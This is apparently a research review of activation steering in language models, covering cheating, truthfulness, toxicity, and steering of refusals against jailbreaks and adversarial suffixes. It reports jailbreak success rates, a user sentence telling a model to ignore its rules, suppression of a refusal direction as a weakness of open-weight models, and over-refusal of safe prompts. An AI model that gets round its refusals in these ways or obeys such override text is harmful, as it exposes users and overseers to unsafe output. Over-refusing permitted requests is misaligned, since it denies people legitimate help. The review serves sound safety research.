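Prompting the model with a page of written rules worked about as well as steering. Meek and colleagues argue that steering should be harder to undo, and they show that one sentence in the user's message telling the model to ignore the rules cancelled most of the prompt's benefit. But they did not test the steered model with the same sentence, so their claim about steering is still a reasonable guess.

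Some of the reduction in cheating could also come from the model giving up sooner. A model that declines to cheat usually submits its work straight away, and the anti-cheating end of the direction partly points toward finishing the task. Giving up sooner would still be better than cheating, but it would not mean that the model had become more honest in general.

To see whether the direction affects honesty more broadly, Meek and colleagues had the model write short stories in which the main character is asked a question and would be worse off for answering truthfully. In one, a man whose stereo broke after the warranty ended could claim that it broke in the post. They generated 20 stories for each of six plots at each strength. The table shows how often the character lied.

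| Plot | Steering away from cheating (−16) | No steering | Steering toward cheating (+16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated résumé | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Broken stereo | 25% | 45% | 90% |
| Missed school play | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Missing loaf of rye | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| Scraped car | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| Stained sweater | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 27% | 33% | 56% |

Steering toward cheating clearly increased lying in the stereo and rye stories. Steering away from it had a much weaker effect, and the fall in the average from 33% to 27% could be chance. In the résumé story, lying was most common when the model was steered away from cheating, but 20 stories are too few to be sure the increase is real. A character's lie is weak evidence about the model's own honesty, since an honest author can write about a liar.

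### Better recall, more abstention or more honesty

ITI's informativeness scores allow a rough estimate of how much of its truthfulness gain came from abstention, and the share appears to vary widely between models. Alpaca's truthfulness rose by 34 points while its informativeness fell by less than 2, so hardly any of its gain can have come from abstention. Vicuna's truthfulness rose by 33 points and its informativeness fell by 9, so perhaps a quarter of the new truthful answers were uninformative. For LLaMA-7B with 5% of the data, the share could be nearly half.

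Alpaca's result is still puzzling, because a model that had become much better at recognising the truth should also have gained more than 4 points on multiple choice. Steering may instead have made the model more likely to contradict a question's premise. Many TruthfulQA questions are based on myths, so contradicting the premise would often produce an answer that is both true and informative. It would help little on ordinary questions, where the premise is usually sound.

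The best evidence that steering improves recall is that the gains transfer to MMLU, where neither abstention nor a sceptical style would obviously help. The gain there was 4.5 points in one weak model from 2023. Cho and colleagues found an improvement of similar size on TruthfulQA with Qwen2-7B. We would also expect gains of a few points if steering only corrects the model's answers to questions where it already gives the correct answer a fair chance.

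TruthfulQA and MMLU cannot show a gain in honesty because they do not establish what the model believes. MASK attempts to do so, and steering produced much larger gains there, of more than 20 points. In that test, the model was under pressure to contradict its own neutral answer, so the truth was available and steering only had to weaken the pressure. On present evidence, there is more reason to expect steering to discourage that kind of lie than to correct a sincere mistake.

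## Steering toward harmless answers

Researchers have steered models to produce less toxic text, refuse harmful requests more often, and refuse innocent ones less often. The last two aims conflict because steering toward refusal tends to affect every request. Much of the work since 2024 has focused on limiting that effect to harmful requests.

### Less toxic text

The simplest steering vector for toxicity comes from the words "Love" and "Hate". In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on each word, subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued other text. A later version of the paper tested this on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The test used 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for measuring toxic continuations, and a dataset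 from /pol/, an abusive message board. The researchers measured toxicity with Perspective and used perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B to measure how unnatural the text was. The table includes two of the five rival methods, which work on next-token probabilities instead of hidden states. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | RealToxicityPrompts: toxicity | Perplexity | /pol/: toxicity | Perplexity |
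|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.127 | 16.0 | 0.323 | 19.3 |
| Activation addition | 0.101 | 20.4 | 0.305 | 48.0 |
| PreADD | 0.099 | 16.7 | 0.234 | 19.3 |
| Language model arithmetic with a classifier | 0.090 | 16.1 | 0.205 | 18.7 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, activation addition cut toxicity by 20% and ranked third of six methods. On /pol/, it cut toxicity by only 6%, ranked last, and more than doubled perplexity. A toxicity score alone would not show this loss of fluency, since garbled text is rarely abusive. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that other methods now perform better than theirs.

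The choice of words may be part of the problem, because "love" and "hate" differ in sentiment, and a sentence can be negative without being abusive. *CausalDetox* (2026) instead generates and contrasts a toxic and a non-toxic paraphrase of the same input, which keeps the topic roughly constant. It then steers selected attention heads, as Inference-Time Intervention does.

Turner and colleagues' toxicity test also had no prompting baseline, although an operator could just ask the model to be polite. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares its steering method with the best of a set of prompts, ranging from "Do not generate toxic content" to a list of strict rules. The chosen prompt gave the least toxic text on held-out examples while the output stayed coherent. This comparison is far more informative than one with an unsteered model, but the paper goes too far in claiming that any method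 that beats this prompt improves on what prompt engineering alone can achieve, because a better prompt may exist.

A model can be detoxified at inference time without a concept direction. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) adjusts the embeddings of the prompt rather than the middle layers. For each prompt, it estimates which small changes to the embeddings would make the continuation less toxic and takes a few steps in that direction. The paper reports robust reductions in toxicity and usually the best balance with fluency among the methods it compared, at least when the model chose its words with little randomness. The method needs several extra runs of the model per prompt, whereas adding a fixed vector takes almost no extra computation.

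### More refusals of harmful requests

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. Zou and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks work by making the model represent a harmful request as harmless. They computed a harmfulness direction in Vicuna-13B from 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions, and used it to classify new instructions with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added a manual jailbreak or an adversarial suffix, which is a string of near-nonsense that an algorithm has optimised to defeat refusals. The model therefore still represented the request as harmful when it complied.

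They then steered along this direction in two ways. One added a fixed vector to every request. The other was conditional and pushed each hidden state further toward the side it was already on, so a request that looked harmless moved further toward harmless. The test used 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless instructions followed, then the percentage of harmful ones refused.

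| Steering | No attack | Manual jailbreak | Adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 / 99 | 98 / 65 | 98 / 16 |
| Fixed vector | 86 / 99 | 95 / 78 | 92 / 81 |
| Conditional | 88 / 99 | 96 / 84 | 92 / 83 |

Steering helped most against the suffix attack, raising refusals from 16% to more than 80%. With no attack, the model already refused 99% of harmful requests, so steering had little room to improve refusals, and it lowered helpfulness by 6 to 8 points. The conditional version did slightly better than the fixed vector, but with about 250 instructions of each kind, a two-point gap is only five answers.

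Contrastive activation addition had weaker effects on refusal. Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on 50 questions, each with two prewritten answers, one of which was a refusal. Steering raised the average probability of the refusal from 0.78 to 0.86. A system prompt that asked for refusals raised it to 0.95 on its own and to 0.92 when combined with steering. When the 7B model wrote its own answers, GPT-4 gave them the same average refusal score, 4.62, with and without steering. A vector can apparently change the choice between two prewritten answers without visibly affecting free text.

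The effect on refusal also seems to shrink in larger models. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied the method to Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, trying every layer. In their fitted curve, the peak effect at 13 billion parameters is less than half that at 7 billion, and it is slightly lower still at 70 billion. They suggest that the additional computation in a larger model outweighs the vector's effect.

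The data are too limited to support the word "laws" in the paper's title. The curve has three constants and is fitted to three models, so it would fit almost any steady decline. The paper also lists stronger vectors and steering at several layers as future experiments, so a large model may only need stronger steering. Safety training may also limit the effect, because a model that already refuses most harmful requests has little room to refuse more.

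### Why adding a refusal direction leads to blanket refusal

Lee, Padhi and colleagues built their refusal vector from 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Explain dark matter", and 100 pairs of response openings, each containing the start of a refusal and the start of a compliant answer. Combining every instruction with every pair gave 10,000 contrasts. Both sides of each contrast have the same instruction, so it cancels in the difference. The resulting vector represents only the act of refusing and contains no information about which requests the model should refuse.

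Adding such a vector shifts the log-odds of refusal by roughly the same amount for every prompt. Suppose those log-odds are −1 for a jailbreak, −2 for an innocent question about a sensitive subject, and −5 for a recipe, which correspond to refusal probabilities of 0.27, 0.12 and 0.01. Adding 4 to each raises the first probability to 0.95, as intended, but also raises the second to 0.88 and the third to 0.27. A larger shift would make the model refuse nearly everything. Adding the vector only when a condition classifies the prompt as harmful leaves the last two log-odds unchanged, as long as those prompts are correctly classified as harmless.

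At moderate steering strengths, the trade-off between safety and over-refusal is gradual. *Steer2Edit* (2026) steered Llama 2 7B Chat and measured over-refusal on about 1,000 borderline but safe prompts from OR-Bench. As the strength rose from zero to 1.5, the safety score rose from 49.9% to 80.1%, and over-refusal from 60.1% to 76.0%. Safety rose about twice as fast, partly because the model already refused most of the borderline prompts before steering. The paper's proposed method, which edits selected components of the model's weights, reached 88.1% safety with 66.4% over-refusal.

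Lee and Padhi's team compared plain and conditional steering on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Plain | Conditional | Harmless: unsteered | Plain | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
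| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

Plain steering made six of the seven models refuse at least 80% of the harmless prompts. Adding the condition cut refusals of harmless prompts to under 7% in every model. But in most models it also lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 7 to 16 percentage points, because the condition did not trigger on some of them. For comparison, Llama 2 13B Chat, which had extensive safety training, refused 88.4% of the same harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones without steering.

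Reversing the condition, so that the model refuses everything outside one category, worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions. Legal questions resemble other requests more closely than hate speech does, so a threshold separates them less accurately. In most categories, the reversed condition did better than a prompt describing the same restriction.

### Conditions on harder prompts

The harmless prompts in that comparison came from an ordinary instruction dataset. One asked for two countries that use the euro, which any reasonable condition should classify as harmless. Maths problems and harmless questions that contain alarming words would be a better test of the condition.

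Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the yes-or-no condition with a matrix that computes a different push for each hidden state:

$$h' = h + \lambda\, \tilde{\Delta} P h.$$

The matrix $P$ removes the components of a hidden state along directions in which harmless states vary, and $\tilde{\Delta}$ turns what is left into the refusal vector. In two dimensions, suppose that harmless states such as (3, 0) and (5, 0) all lie on the horizontal axis. $P$ then keeps only the vertical entry, so these states get no push. If the harmful state (2, 2) gets the full refusal vector, a state at (4, 1) gets half of it. The push therefore varies in strength, and the method can still push a harmless prompt of an unfamiliar kind. Real harmless states vary at least slightly in every direction, so the method treats the directions with the least variation as empty. It also fits a matrix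 for each steered layer, which takes more work than computing a difference of means.

Sheng and colleagues disguised 100 harmful questions with seven jailbreak methods and had GPT-4o judge the replies. They measured over-refusal on the safe prompts in XSTest and reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These are their percentages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
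|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.0 | 92.4 | 81 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0 | 4.0 | 65 |
| Conditional steering | 80.6 | 90.0 | 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 84 |

The plain vector stopped every jailbreak, but it also stopped almost every safe answer. AlphaSteer stopped nearly all the jailbreaks and few safe answers. Results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

Conditional steering scored zero on maths in all three models. Sheng and colleagues infer that the condition misclassified maths problems as malicious prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama still solved 65% of the problems with the plain vector applied to every one. The conditional version probably also used a more damaging vector or steering strength, so its score is weak evidence against conditional steering in general.

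AlphaSteer looks worse, and conditional steering better, in an outside comparison by Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026). *PatchBench* started from 50 harmful prompts per model, all of which the model had answered. For each prompt, it added 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours kept the form of the original request, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent question. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of harmful prompts refused, and the second is the percentage of harmless neighbours not refused.

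| Method | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 40 / 99 | 32 / 99 | 31 / 97 | 18 / 99 |
| Plain steering | 96 / 67 | 90 / 63 | 88 / 48 | 87 / 28 |
| Conditional steering | 83 / 82 | 68 / 91 | 82 / 71 | 59 / 77 |
| AdaSteer | 88 / 84 | 77 / 96 | 89 / 65 | 88 / 87 |
| AlphaSteer | 93 / 94 | 73 / 96 | 88 / 74 | 66 / 95 |

AdaSteer, according to the summary in *ALTSTEER* (2026), sets the steering strength for each prompt using both a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Models answered far more harmless neighbours under all three selective methods than under plain steering, but no method was best in every model. AlphaSteer made Llama 3.1 8B refuse about a quarter of the harmless neighbours, although it had lowered the XSTest score by only about one point in Sheng and colleagues' test of the same model. Most of the refused neighbours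 shared the form of a harmful request but not its vocabulary. These may be the unfamiliar harmless prompts that the matrix fails to protect.

A general ability test would miss this kind of damage. With conditional steering, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.07 points, while its refusal rate on harmless neighbours rose by 26 points.

### Fewer refusals of innocent requests

Some models refuse too many safe requests even without steering. XSTest measures this with 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 contrasting prompts that are unsafe. In *SCANS*, Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat refused 58% of the safe prompts, and they proposed a training-free correction.

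SCANS uses the difference between the mean hidden states for 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions as its refusal direction. To decide whether to steer the model toward or away from refusal on a new request, it appends an agreeable opening such as "Sure" to the request and measures how the hidden state changes. If the change resembles the average change for harmful requests, SCANS steers toward refusal. Otherwise it steers away. It measures the change because the hidden state alone would be unreliable, since an over-cautious model may represent safe and unsafe requests similarly.

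The table gives refusal rates in percent, before and after SCANS. OKTest is a set of 300 safe questions that contain harmful-sounding words.

| Model | XSTest, safe | OKTest, safe | XSTest, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 58.0 → 9.2 | 53.7 → 0.3 | 100.0 → 93.5 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.4 → 7.2 | 20.3 → 0.3 | 99.5 → 97.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.8 → 5.6 | 19.0 → 3.0 | 88.0 → 87.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.8 → 9.2 | 19.3 → 3.3 | 98.0 → 93.5 |

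False refusals fell by an average of 24.7 percentage points on XSTest and 26.3 on OKTest. With the correction, Llama 2 7B answered 122 more safe prompts but refused 13 fewer unsafe ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what those 13 answers contained, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. Cao and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, but they checked the counts against human judgements.

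The harmful examples came from AdvBench, which consists mostly of commands, and the harmless ones from TruthfulQA, which consists of questions, so the direction might distinguish commands from questions rather than harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is unlikely to be the main effect, because the unsafe prompts in XSTest are also questions and the models still refused most of them.

Simpler methods were less reliable. A prompt that warned against exaggerated caution lowered false refusals on XSTest from 58.0% to 36.4% in Llama 2 7B, but raised them slightly in both Vicuna models. Self-CD, which contrasts the model's output probabilities during decoding, came close to SCANS on XSTest in Llama 2 7B, with 14.8% false refusals and 97.5% of unsafe prompts refused. In Vicuna 7B, it lowered false refusals to 10.0%, but also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts from 88.0% to 83.0%.

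Another approach is to correct the steering vector by removing the part associated with false refusals. Sheng and colleagues tested one such method, Surgical, as a defence against jailbreaks. With it, Gemma 2 9B answered 87.6% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 82.0%, but Llama 3.1 8B answered 62.0%, down from 92.4%. A corrected vector still acts on every prompt, so if it still pushes toward refusal in general, it affects harmless requests too.

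*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest's prompts may have become less challenging for the best models, which would also make XSTest less useful as a test. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 97.2% of the safe prompts without steering, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Prompts built around a model's own failures, like those in *PatchBench*, are less likely to become too easy.

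A harmless reply to a dangerous request can offer a constructive alternative instead of a flat refusal. *ALTSTEER* coordinates two kinds of steering while the model writes, one toward refusal and one toward such an alternative. A method like this needs a different measure of success, because a refusal rate doesn't count useful alternatives.

### One refusal direction or many

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal. Adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. Suppressing it weakens refusals of harmful ones, which is a vulnerability in open-weight models. Later work has challenged the idea that refusal depends on a single direction.

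The first challenge is that more than one direction may control refusal. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that mediate refusal and together form a cone. A cone contains every positively weighted sum of the vectors that define it. For example, the cone of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the quarter of the plane between them, which includes (0.6, 0.8). If refusal has this structure, a difference of means finds one of many usable directions.

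The second challenge comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025), which presents evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. Zou and colleagues' jailbreak experiment fits this account well, since their harmfulness reading was still over 90% accurate under the adversarial suffix, while the model refused only 16% of harmful requests. The separation also explains why adding a condition to refusal steering helps. A refusal vector makes the model refuse without checking whether the request is harmful, and the condition restores a form of that check.

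Joad and colleagues tested whether different reasons for refusing have different directions. They computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, requests too incomplete to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or ability.

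These cosines are hard to interpret because Joad and colleagues computed most of the directions by subtracting the same benign average. If the averages for two categories and the benign average are all equally far apart, they form a triangle with 60-degree angles, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Two categories with nothing in common could therefore have a similarity of 0.5. The figures show that the directions differ, but they are poor evidence of a shared refusal component.

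Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unsteered model had refused half of each. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions made it refuse 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the benign ones. Across Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, about chance. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as a single control over how often the model refuses.

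Most of these results come from steering strengths at which the model refuses nearly everything, so any two directions would look alike. In one of the few exceptions, steering Llama along the direction for incomplete requests led it to refuse 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of benign ones, so the trade-off was just as poor at a lower refusal rate. The test is also unusually severe, because half of its prompts are ones the model had already got wrong. On the *PatchBench* prompts, plain steering did separate harmful from harmless requests to some extent.

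The directions differed more in the wording of the refusals. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, while steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar effect for two directions, one for refusals over missing knowledge and one for refusals over safety. Both generally raised refusal rates, most strongly in a Llama model, and each changed the reason the model gave for refusing.

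To explain the common effect, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, while others appeared only with a particular style or subject. Steering along an average of ten refusal features gave much the same trade-off as the original directions. Choosing a different refusal direction is therefore unlikely to make a model more selective. An operator who wants a more selective model needs a reliable test of which requests are harmful.

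## Testing whether the gain is real and reliable

Most of the gains described so far are benchmark averages, usually measured against the same model without steering. These results don't show whether a good prompt would have done as well, or whether steering made many answers worse even though the average improved.

### Against prompting and fine-tuning

In 2023, putting a few worked examples in the prompt beat Inference-Time Intervention on equal data. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering on a much larger scale. It tested whether Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B could be made to work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a short prompt about each concept. Most of the other methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed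 the concept.

A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}.$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Broken text about the Golden Gate Bridge and a fluent answer that never mentions it therefore both score zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength using five instructions and measured the result on five others. They also tested how well each method could detect the concept in existing text. The table shows averages over two layers in each model.

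| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit of hidden states) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (small added weight matrices) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
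| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference of means detected concepts best, but its steering score was only about a quarter of prompting's. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well but hardly steered the model. The same gap between detecting a concept and steering with it therefore appears across 500 concepts.

Two of the several replies to *AxBench* defended sparse autoencoders. *AxBench* had relied on existing labels for the autoencoders' features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) nearly tripled their steering scores by choosing features by their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled the features from tagged forum posts and scored close to LoRA but below prompting. They add that prompting has an advantage in this comparison because developers trained these models to follow instructions.

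Other researchers responded by training the steering vector. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting on Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. When the task was to suppress a concept, their method also withstood jailbreaks that defeated prompt-based suppression.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, went past prompting on *AxBench* itself. They ran models with and without a steering prompt, subtracted the hidden states, and found that the prompt changed some tokens strongly and others barely. A fixed vector treats them all alike. Their replacement computes a strength for each token:

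$$h' = h + \alpha \max(0,\; h \cdot w + b)\, z.$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, and $z$, $w$ and $b$ are all learned. With $w$ = (0, 1) and $b$ = −0.5, steering adds half of $\alpha z$ to a hidden state of (2, 1) and nothing to a hidden state of (2, 0). The version that acts at every layer and imitates the prompted model's hidden states scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

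On a test of formatting instructions in Gemma-2-9B, prompting still outperformed the best of these trained methods, with 85.7% accuracy against 71.9%. Combining prompting with steering reached 93.1%.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) then compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the same two Gemma models. Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage elsewhere. So steering can now beat prompting on the target behaviour alone, but the methods that do so need training, and a difference of means is still far behind.

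It is less clear how far this ranking applies to truthfulness. A chat model can follow an instruction to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but it may not be able to follow an instruction to be truthful. Zou and colleagues found that telling a model to be truthful did not improve its standard accuracy on TruthfulQA. A prompt also loses its advantage when a user can write another prompt that overrides it. These are reasons to run the comparison separately for truthfulness and refusal, and to put as much effort into the prompt as into the vector.

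Fine-tuning also compares better with steering on truthfulness than it did in the 2023 results. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used a very small weight update to train Alpaca-7B on 60% of TruthfulQA to prefer the true reference answers to the false ones. On held-out questions, the fine-tuned model scored nearly perfectly on truth and informativeness together, far better than Inference-Time Intervention.

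### Written answers and multiple choice

Steering can raise a model's multiple-choice score without making the answers it writes more truthful. Suppose the model gives a true reference answer a probability of 0.001 and a false one 0.002. If steering raises the true answer's probability to 0.003, the question now counts as correct. But the model would still write each of these answers only about once in every few hundred attempts, and its usual answer may be as false as before.

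Wang and Veitch found this difference when they tested whether it matters which heads Inference-Time Intervention selects. They compared 16 attention heads chosen by probe accuracy, as in the original method, with random sets of 16. With the usual difference-of-means vectors, steering the selected heads worked much better, and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

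They then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads, by training it with the same preference method as before. If $o$ is the combined output of the attention heads in a layer, the edit to the residual stream is

$$h' = h + (a \cdot o)\, W b,$$

where $W$ maps the heads' outputs into the stream. The vector $b$ plays the part of the steering vector and is zero outside the chosen heads, and $a \cdot o$ sets its strength for each token. With these trained edits, random heads were often just as good as selected ones at making written answers truthful. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 single heads picked at random. Five of them worked about as well as fine-tuning without any restriction on heads, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

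The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple choice, but the written answers give no support for the idea that truthfulness is located in those heads. A researcher who looked only at the multiple-choice score could have concluded that it is.

Steering can also corrupt a model's free text while leaving its choice between two answer letters intact. Both formats are therefore worth reporting, with written answers as the main result if the operator intends to use those.

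### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined the effect on each question separately. They used Panickssery and colleagues' method on 40 multiple-choice datasets, covering personas, sycophancy, TruthfulQA and risky behaviour, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question they measured the log-odds $m$ of the target answer at seven strengths $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line:

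$$m(\lambda) \approx m_0 + s\lambda.$$

The slope $s$ is the steerability. If the log-odds are −2, 0 and 2 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 2. Tan and colleagues call a question anti-steerable if its slope is negative, which means that steering toward the behaviour makes the model less likely to choose it.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. Some datasets had two separate clusters of slopes. One of these offers a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, and an average slope between the clusters would describe hardly any of its questions.

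Part of the variation came from the answer format. In some datasets the vector worked much better when the target answer was A, and in others when it was B. "Yes" and "No" showed similar differences. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data, which removes the letter from the average difference, but the model's response to the vector evidently still depended on the letter. Correcting the model's general preference for one letter would not help, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer. In many datasets, these biases left most of the variation unexplained.

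Datasets that steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The two models differ in size, design and training data, so steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model.

### Changed prompts

Tan and colleagues also tested each vector on prompts that differed from those used to derive it. They added text for or against the target behaviour to the user's message, or made the system prompt and the user's message conflict. Steerability under the original and changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors that worked under the original prompts therefore usually worked under the changed ones, but less well on average, and for several behaviours they failed.

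Transfer was somewhat worse when the changed prompt had altered the model's unsteered behaviour. The correlations were weak (−0.26 and −0.46), but they suggest a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model toward something it does not normally do.

Yang and colleagues ran a harsher test by applying vectors and prompts developed in English to instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on the same 0-to-2 scales as *AxBench*, first for English and then averaged over the other four languages. The last column shows the share of the overall gain that carried over.

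| Method | Rise in concept score | Fall in instruction score | Fall in fluency | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 92% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |

Steering with the difference of means expressed the concept as strongly in the other languages as in English, but it lowered answer quality more than twice as much in those languages. A test of the concept alone would have missed this loss and shown perfect transfer.

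### Predicting which behaviours will steer

If steerability depends mostly on the examples, it might be possible to predict it from their hidden states before steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested this in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of the behaviours Tan and colleagues had studied, using 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per behaviour.

The first predictor is how closely the training differences agree in direction. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the two hidden states in pair $i$, and let the steering vector $v$ be the average of these differences. The agreement is the average cosine similarity between each $\Delta_i$ and $v$. In the four-statement example, both differences are (3, 4), so the agreement is 1. Pairing the statements the other way gives differences of (1, 6) and (5, 2), which leaves $v$ unchanged but lowers the agreement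 to 0.87. The measure is therefore only meaningful if the pairs match in content.

The individual differences pointed largely the same way as the vector for the six most steerable behaviours, but were scattered for the six least steerable, with some at right angles to the vector. Behaviours with higher agreement tended to have larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

The second predictor is separation along the steering direction. After projecting the two groups of hidden states onto it, one divides the distance between their means by their typical spread:

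$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}.$$

If the means are 5 apart and both groups have a standard deviation of 2, $d'$ is 2.5. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with a higher $d'$. The thesis concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extended this to six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The 38 datasets included Ying and colleagues' five types of truth and seven safety datasets. Its best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. In the four-statement example, the squared length is 25 and the variances sum to 4, so the ratio is 6.25.

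Across datasets and layers, this ratio correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Agreement among the differences correlated almost as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82. The overall correlation was 0.76, which leaves roughly 40% of the variation unexplained. It hardly changed after the researchers controlled for dataset or layer.

To find out why the ratio works, they built artificial hidden states with a known true direction. The ratio correlated strongly with the cosine between the estimated and true directions (rank correlation 0.91), but not with how much the features overlapped. So a low ratio may mean the examples have produced the wrong direction. In a real model, nobody knows the true direction, and the evidence there is correlational. Both studies measured steering only with multiple-choice questions.

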